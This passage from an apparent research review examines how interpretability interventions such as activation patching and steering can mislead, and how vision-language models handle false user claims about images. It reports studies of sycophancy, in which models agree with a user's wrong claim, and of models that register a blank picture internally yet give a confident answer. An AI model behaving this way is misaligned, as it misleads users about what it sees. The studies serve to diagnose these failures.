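So far, the argument has assumed that the repaired run works roughly like an ordinary one. An intervention can also produce the right answer by a route that plays no part in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that shows how. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and returns $x$:

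$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input through to the output. The first value varies but has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is always 0. Suppose we run the network on $x=1$ and patch in hidden values from a run on $x=5$, but only along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. This is the answer for $x=5$, even though the patch did not change $h_3$, the value that normally carries it.

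The same effect appeared in GPT-2 Small, an early text-only model. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John went to a store, John gave something to someone, and the model had to supply the name "Mary". The researchers trained a direction inside one MLP to reverse the model's choice. Patching along it reduced the margin between the two names by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased the margin. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

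*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can be meaningful rather than illusions. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that, in the tiny network, rotating the hidden coordinates turns the suspicious direction into the one that carries the signal. If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component, that is a warning sign but not proof, because the same was true of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted (140.7% against 123.6%). In VLMs, this concern applies most to directions trained to change the answer, such as the one that switches between image and prior in *Seeing or Knowing?*. Replacing a whole activation avoids this problem because it does not separate one direction from the rest.

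Averaged directions have a related weakness. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small network containing a unit that is active only when $h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4$ is positive. In their example, this never happens in natural states of class A or class B. They added the average difference between the classes to a class-B state:

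$$(0,0,1,0) + (0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$$

The sum is now $0.5+0.5-1+0.5=0.5$, so the unit becomes active and by itself changes the network's decision to A. When the researchers moved the state back into the range of natural class-A states, the decision no longer changed. Steering computes the same kind of average and often multiplies it. But if an unnatural state differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore, the difference doesn't affect the answer.

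A patch can restore the right answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four text-only models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. Three types of pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. For these types, on a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of successful patches along trained directions depended mainly on the planted pathways. The distance between an altered activation and its nearest natural neighbour did not reveal these cases, and on that task the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

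A test on neurons further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen held each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, and checked how much of the decision remained. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside that range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, but those interventions used trained directions that the researchers had kept separate from the model's main directions of variation. The test is also unreliable when each neuron is within its range but the combination is unusual. These results suggest more caution about trained directions than about ordinary patches, though nobody seems to have run the same test on a repaired VLM.

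The choice of comparison run can also change the conclusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the prompt either by adding noise to the landmark's name or by swapping in another landmark, then restored the activations of MLPs in neighbouring layers. The largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped landmark. In another task, noise made an attention head look harmful when it normally helps the model. They recommend swapping in similar words, which gives the model an ordinary prompt. They also recommend measuring the difference between two logits, because a probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

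To make a donor prompt from a misled one, replacing "I think it's brown" with a sentence of the same length on another subject would be safer than the obvious change to "I think it's yellow". That change puts the right answer in the donor prompt, so patching could again transplant the answer.

Counting only changed answers can also mislead, because information that seems to have been cut off may still have a weaker effect. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten VLMs which quarter of a picture contained an object, with no false claim in the prompt. At the words for the object, they pushed the activations towards a different quarter, by five times the average difference between the activations for the two quarters. When the prompt asked only for a letter, this changed more answers than a random push did in every model. When the prompt said "Let's think step by step",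 the effect on the highest-ranked letter almost disappeared in eight models. Yet in InternVL3-8B, the push still raised the target letter's logit by 0.42.

### A visual report without perception

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues provide the hardest case for the six-step argument. They took 108 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects, and for each one chose an object not among its labels. No user made a claim. To build a direction for pizza, for example, they averaged the image-token activations for a picture of pizza and subtracted the average over pictures of all their concepts. They added such directions to the image tokens in layer 21 of Gemma-3-27B, scaled to 20% of the existing activations' length.

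With an absent object's direction injected, the model mentioned that object in 87% of its one-sentence captions. In one example, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. It never mentioned the object without an injection, or when the injected direction was random or for an unrelated object.

The restored answer does not show that the model had already seen the object, because the direction itself carried the object's identity. This is true even though the direction came from other pictures, the model named a specific object, and random directions had no such effect. A direction for "yellow" could likewise restore the right answer about a banana without the model having perceived its colour. To support the claim that the model had seen correctly, a direction must be computed on other pictures and must also restore the answers for pictures with different right answers.

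The model's own account of what it saw doesn't settle the question. In another test, the researchers told Gemma that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, and showed it a grey image. When they injected one at the image tokens in layer 21, Gemma reported the injected object as visible in 47% to 49% of trials, and reported an injected thought in at most 2%.

Direct questions about the object were more informative. When asked whether the absent object was in the photograph, the model said yes in 7% of cases before the injection and 12% to 19% after it. Random and unrelated directions produced similar increases. The model said yes for 96% of the objects that were there. If an answer returns in a caption but the model doesn't confirm it when asked directly, the intervention may therefore have produced it. This evidence comes from a single model, and the difference might be smaller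 for colours than for whole objects.

In the same study, another repair did let the model report information it already had. The researchers injected a concept, such as "airplane", at the positions where Gemma produced its reply. With one version of the prompt, the model never reported an injection. The researchers then added a second direction that made the model more likely to say it had noticed something, and it named the injected concept correctly in 38.7% of trials. The second direction could not have supplied the name, because it was computed from trials with other concepts.

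Here the researchers knew the information was present because they had injected it. With another version of the prompt, the same direction produced false alarms in 83% of trials without an injection, including invented thoughts such as "apple". So a fixed direction can help the model report specific information under one prompt and cause false reports under another. With a photograph, the experimenter doesn't know in advance what the model has extracted, and has to establish that separately.

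### A design that would support the inference

The best test would use an open model that receives the photograph before the user's claim, and a set of pictures showing each object in many colours. In neutral runs, the model's answers should change with the photograph, and its accuracy should fall to chance when a grey or unrelated picture replaces the photograph. That would establish that the image tokens contain the colour in a form the model can use.

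The experimenter would choose a small group of attention heads using one set of objects and colours, then test them on a new set by replacing their outputs with averages in runs where the user makes a false claim. The restored answers should match the photograph, and do so more often than the best guessing without it could achieve, in both captions and replies to direct questions. They should also stay correct when the activations of later neurons are kept within their natural range.

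To test whether the misled run had already extracted the colour, the experimenter would also replace the image tokens with those of a grey picture, starting at the layer of the first removed head. A neutral run would still have to produce "yellow" after the same replacement, to show that the colour normally reaches other positions by that layer. If the misled run also produced "yellow" with the grey tokens in place, its earlier layers must have extracted the colour despite the false claim. If it produced "yellow" only when later layers still had access to the photograph, the misled run may never have extracted the colour.

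Evidence of suppression would require measuring the model before and after the chosen heads act. Before they act, "yellow" should score higher than every other colour at the answer position of the misled run, and this lead should change with the photograph. After they act, "yellow" should fall relative to an uninvolved colour such as "green" as well as to "brown". Removing the heads should prevent that fall, and copying their outputs from the misled run into the neutral run should cause it.

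## Was the correct answer hidden or never settled?

When a model agrees with a user who calls a yellow banana brown, it may have formed the answer "yellow" and then suppressed it (suppression), or made too little use of the colour in the image tokens (disuse). It may also have registered some mismatch between the claim and the photograph without settling on either colour (uncertainty), or treated the claim as evidence about the banana and given it more weight than the photograph (weighing).

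| Account | What the answer position should show | What should bring "yellow" back |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | "Yellow" leads, and then a component lowers it | Removing that component |
| Disuse | Little sign of "yellow", or a sign that later layers ignore | A stronger route from the image tokens to the answer |
| Uncertainty | Neither colour has a clear lead | Better visual evidence, but not a forced choice |
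| Weighing | A margin that follows the total evidence on each side | A clearer picture or a weaker claim, by degrees |

No published study appears to have compared all four accounts under a user's false claim. The evidence again comes mostly from related conflicts.

### Chest X-rays with the wrong report

The most direct argument for uncertainty comes from Eldagla and colleagues, who tested conflicts between an image and a retrieved document. They used 738 chest X-rays, pairing each once with its own report and once with a wrong one. The wrong report described an abnormality for the 257 normal X-rays and a normal chest for the 481 abnormal ones. The table shows how the models labelled the wrong reports, and no model ever chose "contradicts".

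| Model | Normal X-ray: supports, inconclusive, no valid label | Abnormal X-ray: supports, inconclusive, no valid label |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.4%, 0%, 78.6% | 38.5%, 0%, 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.4%, 0%, 50.6% | 74.4%, 0%, 25.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.0%, 14.8%, 6.2% | 97.3%, 2.7%, 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.6%, 0.4%, 0% | 99.2%, 0.8%, 0% |

Linear probes on the last token's activations separated matched from mismatched pairs with scores of 0.638 to 0.654. BiomedCLIP, a separate model that scores how well medical images and texts match, reached at most 0.595. Eldagla and colleagues concluded that the models contained a weak signal of the mismatch, and they tried to elicit it in InternVL2-8B.

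The researchers subtracted the average activation for matched pairs from the average for mismatched pairs and steered the model along this direction at six strengths. The model never said "contradicts" at any of them. At the highest strength, "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. When the researchers removed the "inconclusive" option, the model said "contradicts" for 3.0% of the wrong reports beside normal X-rays, none of those beside abnormal X-rays, and 1.3% of correct reports. Attention from the text to the image tokens was also slightly lower in mismatched pairs. The researchers inferred that the model had left the mismatch unresolved rather than concealed a contradiction.

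However, the probes may not have detected a mismatch at all. If the matched set contains the same X-rays, as its size and the cross-validation suggest, it has 257 normal reports and 481 abnormal ones. The mismatched set has the reverse. A classifier that ignored the X-ray and guessed "mismatch" for every normal report would then score

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{481}{738}-\frac{257}{738}\right)\approx 0.652$$

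All four probes scored about this much. Keeping both versions of an X-ray in the same cross-validation fold doesn't remove the problem. Eldagla and colleagues recommend that future work test for it by training a probe on the report alone.

The steering direction probably has the same flaw. If it mostly points from abnormal reports to normal ones, steering along it wouldn't reveal a hidden contradiction even if the model had one. The small difference in attention could also come from the wording of the reports. The steering test was apparently small too. All its published percentages are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that it used 59 cases and that "inconclusive" answers rose by only five.

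The forced choice has a different weakness, which is that removing "inconclusive" changed little because InternVL2-8B had rarely chosen it. A model that detected a contradiction but answered "supports" could keep doing so. An undecided model should have chosen "contradicts" fairly often when it had only two options. InternVL2-8B almost never did, which suggests a strong bias toward "supports" that doesn't fit the uncertainty account well either.

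Eldagla and colleagues didn't test whether the models could tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one without a report. If they couldn't, the models had no correct answer that could be hidden or unsettled. The researchers acknowledge this gap, along with the coarse direction, the single medical domain and the use of only one model for steering. Their study documents a serious failure to flag wrong reports but doesn't establish its cause.

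### Noticing a blank picture

A model can also detect that something is wrong and still answer confidently. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced photographs with black rectangles and asked the original questions. They call the resulting failure "visual sycophancy", although no user made a false claim or applied pressure. A black picture contains no answer to restore, so a model could at most hide that it can't see anything.

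A case counted as visual sycophancy if the black picture made a sentence such as "The image is completely black" clearly more probable, changed the model's output probabilities, and the model still gave a definite answer. In the current version of the paper, this happened in 28.1% of 9,000 cases from nine models. In another 47.8%, the models detected the black picture and declined to answer.

The first version, with seven models, reported 69.6% visual sycophancy and no refusals. It compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, so the comparison counted even explicit refusals as invented answers. The old rule classified 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's cases as visual sycophancy, although the model invented an answer in only 1.1%.

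The corrected average ranges from 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% for Pixtral-12B. Human readers checked 25 replies in this category and found that 20 gave no sign that the picture was blank. Models can evidently register a problem that their replies don't mention.

Meeting the threshold does not show that a model is concealing an answer, because the best-matching sentence can become about 4.5 times as probable per token and still be very improbable. Hong and Quan now claim only that the models' layers register the blank picture. They have withdrawn the stronger claim that the models preserve relevant visual evidence and ignore it.

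### Evidence that the model doesn't use

For ordinary errors about photographs, the disuse account has better support. Veikherman and colleagues studied questions about colour, material and shape that contained no false claims. They estimated that the necessary evidence was present in the model in at least 77.5% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 61.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. This fits the finding by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues that models encode an object's colour about equally well whether or not they use it.

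Veikherman and colleagues also derived an upper bound on $\mu$, the share of errors in which the evidence was present:

$$\mu \le \frac{P(\text{probe finds evidence in the original})}{P(\text{probe finds evidence in an enhanced copy})}$$

The enhanced copies blur everything except the object. For LLaVA-1.6, the blurring raised the probe's detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%. This gives an upper bound of about 97%, which barely limits the estimate.

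The lower bound relies on the probe giving false evidence no more often in the original pictures than in the degraded copies. This assumption could fail because the noise over the object in the copies hides what the object is as well as its colour. In the original picture, a probe might find "yellow" at a banana's image tokens because they identify a banana, even if the model had encoded nothing about this banana's colour. The bound would then be too high.

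Raising attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the supposedly repairable errors remained, even though the researchers had supplied the object's location. Some of the evidence the probe found may have been in a form that the attention heads couldn't use.

If a misled model answered correctly from the image in the neutral run, its later failure differs from an ordinary error because the image evidence was able to reach the output. To attribute that failure to the model not using the evidence, one would have to show that the false claim disrupted the route from the evidence to the output, which studying ordinary errors can't establish.

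A single model can also fail at different points on different tasks. In Zhaoning Zhang's squiggle test, again without false claims, Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the answer position contained information about the right match that had no detectable effect on its answer. A probe of these activations was still 21.3 points more accurate than the model after the scores of the four answer letters were adjusted to remove any general preference among them. When the shapes had familiar names, the model could identify the marked shape and find the letter beside a named shape. Based on its accuracy on these two steps, it should have scored about 82% on the whole task, but it scored 63%.

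When the task was to match corresponding parts of different objects, such as the same ear on two cats, there was no such gap between the probe at the answer position (43.3% accuracy) and the model (43.8%). Comparing the image tokens directly was 16.3 points more accurate than the probe.

Training 32 selected attention heads raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on this task from 43.0% to 71.2%, while training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%. In InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 60.5% with selected heads and to 58.4% with random ones. Most of the gain therefore came from training on 2,000 examples of the task rather than from repairing one weak connection, and choosing the right heads added only a few extra points.

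The selected heads did better in a more specific test. Zhang trained small adjustments to the attention components of every layer, then copied only the selected heads' attention patterns into the original model. This recovered 21% to 51% of the fully trained model's gain, while random heads recovered at most 7%. Sharpening the original heads' attention did not help, so the training must have improved the comparison itself. Training the selected heads to match parts of objects also lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6%.

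### A ceiling on restoration

Undoing the effect of a false claim, even with a perfect patch from the neutral run, can only return a model to the answer it would have given without the claim. Lai and Huang found that this limit can be low, and that a model may be able to get more from a picture than its neutral answer suggests.

Lai and Huang used 499 pictures that defy common sense and added a false sentence supporting the common-sense answer, presented as external text rather than as a user's opinion. In one procedure, a model first described the picture, given the question but not the false text. They either scored this description as the answer or gave it to the same model in a second call, along with the question and the false text. A variant also included the false text when the model wrote the description.

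| Model | Picture alone | Picture and false text | Description alone | Description and false text combined | Combined, but false text shown before the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 49.7% | 84.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 86.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 39.7% | 79.9% | 71.7% |
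| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 32.5% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 48.3% | 68.0% | 64.5% |

GPT-5.1's activations are not public, but if someone could patch them, a perfect patch from the picture-only run would raise its accuracy from 7.9% to 26.3%. The restoration score would be 1, yet almost three quarters of the answers would still be wrong. The model reached 84.2% with the two-step procedure, so it can get much more from these pictures. To reach that level, an intervention would have to improve how the model reads the picture as well as remove the influence of the text.

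The other five models did better with the false text than without any text, so undoing its whole effect would have made them worse. The prompt with the text also told them to prioritize the picture, which may explain some of their improvement. A neutral prompt is a poor target for restoration if the model already answers badly under it.

The two-step scores do not show what GPT-5.1 had computed when it gave the wrong answer. Writing a description gives the model extra computation and may bring out details a short answer would not have used. Lai and Huang also acknowledge that the rise from 49.7% to 84.2% may come partly from turning a long description into a direct answer. The rise is unlikely to come from a push to reject the text, because the same procedure scored 79.4% when the text was true.

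The low starting score may not be due only to the text being false, because GPT-5.1 also did worse when the added text was true. It scored 17.8% with the picture and a true sentence, compared with 26.3% with the picture alone. The source of the false text mattered too. On 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with false sentences written by GPT-4o, and 85.0% with the two-step procedure. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false sentences for the main test, so the 7.9% may reflect those sentences as much as it reflects GPT-5.1.

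Showing GPT-5.1 the false text before it wrote the description lowered its final accuracy by 20.5 points. The text must therefore have changed the description as well as the final choice. This is hard to explain if suppression acts only after the model has read the picture correctly. But a description is also an output, so the model could have left out something it had encoded. The same change lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 8.2 points in four other models and raised it by 5.2 points in Kimi K2.5.

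### When the claim outweighs the picture

On the weighing account, visual evidence can contribute to the model's decision and still be outweighed. The additive formula by Vankadaru and DuTell is a simple version of this account for conflicts between an image and a model's prior. When they blurred pictures at the model's input size, the strongest blur lowered the share of answers that matched the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. Adding a few words to strengthen or weaken the prior also moved the decisions of three LLaVA-type models in the predicted direction.

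GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave the image-consistent answer more often when the pictures were clearer. In the open models, removing the heads that carry image evidence lowered the margin by similar amounts whether the picture agreed or disagreed with the prior. This is the expected result if models add visual evidence to their prior and have no special process for conflicts.

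The formula still explains only 3% to 10% of the variation between pictures, probably in part because it measures clarity by the amount of blur. The same blur can hide a small object completely but leave a large one recognizable.

A much closer fit comes from Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They studied conflicts between a picture and a text passage, and measured the evidence from each source separately for every question. In terms of the margin between the image answer and the text answer, their rule is

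$$m = \pi + \beta_V e_V - \beta_T e_T$$

Here $\pi$ is the margin with neither source, $e_V$ is how far the picture alone moves the margin towards the image answer, and $e_T$ is how far the text alone moves it the other way. The weights $\beta_V$ and $\beta_T$ are the same for every question in a dataset. If both weights are 1 and the sources are independent given the true answer, the model combines them as an ideal Bayesian observer would.

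Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior favours "yellow" by 1 logit, the picture adds 3, and a text claim of "brown" has a strength of 6. If $\beta_V=1$ and $\beta_T=0.6$, the margin is $1+3-3.6=+0.4$, and the model answers "yellow". If the text's strength rises to 8, the margin becomes $1+3-4.8=-0.8$, and the model answers "brown" even though it still gives the text less weight than the picture.

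Barua and colleagues tested four open models on 2,765 questions. They blurred the pictures and replaced growing shares of the words in the passages. They fitted the two weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then predicted the margins on new questions with both degraded. The rule explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the margin. A rule that followed only the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. The same weights also worked when they blacked out parts of the pictures and made the passages less relevant.

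This percentage isn't directly comparable with Vankadaru and DuTell's. Barua and colleagues predicted the size of the margin across very different levels of degradation, while Vankadaru and DuTell predicted which of two answers would win. Barua and colleagues also measured the evidence separately for each question, which gave them much more information about individual cases.

With clean inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence, as expected, because the passage points directly to an answer while the model has to interpret the picture. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as pictures. But on one set of everyday scenes, its text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as its visual evidence, so the text still contributed almost twice as much as the picture after weighting. A model can therefore follow false text often even if it has no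 bias towards text.

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) applied a similar test to false retrieved documents. They measured the text evidence by showing the document with a grey picture. InternVL3-8B gave the text 0.680 times as much weight as the picture, while a LLaVA model with half a billion parameters gave it 1.322 times as much. In all four models tested, the text and the picture each counted for less when combined than when alone.

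They also paired questions so that the picture and the document swapped answers. For instance, one picture might show a dog while the document says "cat", and the other might show a cat while the document says "dog". In 27.9% to 40.6% of pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, so it followed the picture in one case and the document in the other. A test that used only one question from each pair would count many of these preferences for a word as deference to the document.

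When the document was false, the models abandoned 34.8% to 71.4% of the answers they had previously got right. But the original prompts included a document with the right answer, so the models may never have found some of those answers in the picture.

### An outweighed answer can look suppressed

Weighing can produce the same logit-lens pattern as suppression. If evidence from the photograph reaches the answer position in an earlier layer than evidence from the claim, "yellow" will rank first until the claimed answer overtakes it, as in the false-passage experiments by Li and colleagues, even if no component lowers its logit.

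The opposite confusion is also possible, because the final margins would still fit an additive rule if a component subtracted 3 logits from "yellow" whenever the prompt said "brown". Barua and colleagues therefore offer their rule as a description of what the models compute, and it leaves open which components do this.

Their data do count against one kind of interference, in which stronger text reduces the influence of the picture. If that happened, the effect of each source would depend on the strength of the other, but adding a term for this interaction increased the explained variation by at most 0.1 percentage points. At least for text passages, a false statement seems to compete with the visual evidence more than it suppresses it.

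The same method could test the effect of a user's claim. Researchers would measure the margin with the claim and a grey picture, with the real picture and no claim, and with neither. They could fit the weights on some questions and predict the margin on others where the claim and picture conflict. If the measured margins favoured the claim much more than predicted, and especially if the gap grew with the strength of the visual evidence, simple weighing would not fully explain the failure.

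Existing results are mixed on whether models weigh users' claims as evidence. In text-only tests, Shapira and colleagues found that an apparently credible source influenced models more than an ordinary user did, which is what we would expect if models weigh claims this way. But in tests on images by Islam and colleagues, a bare assertion from the user did more damage overall than an appeal to authority. If models do weigh such claims as evidence, they don't consistently give more weight to better-supported claims.
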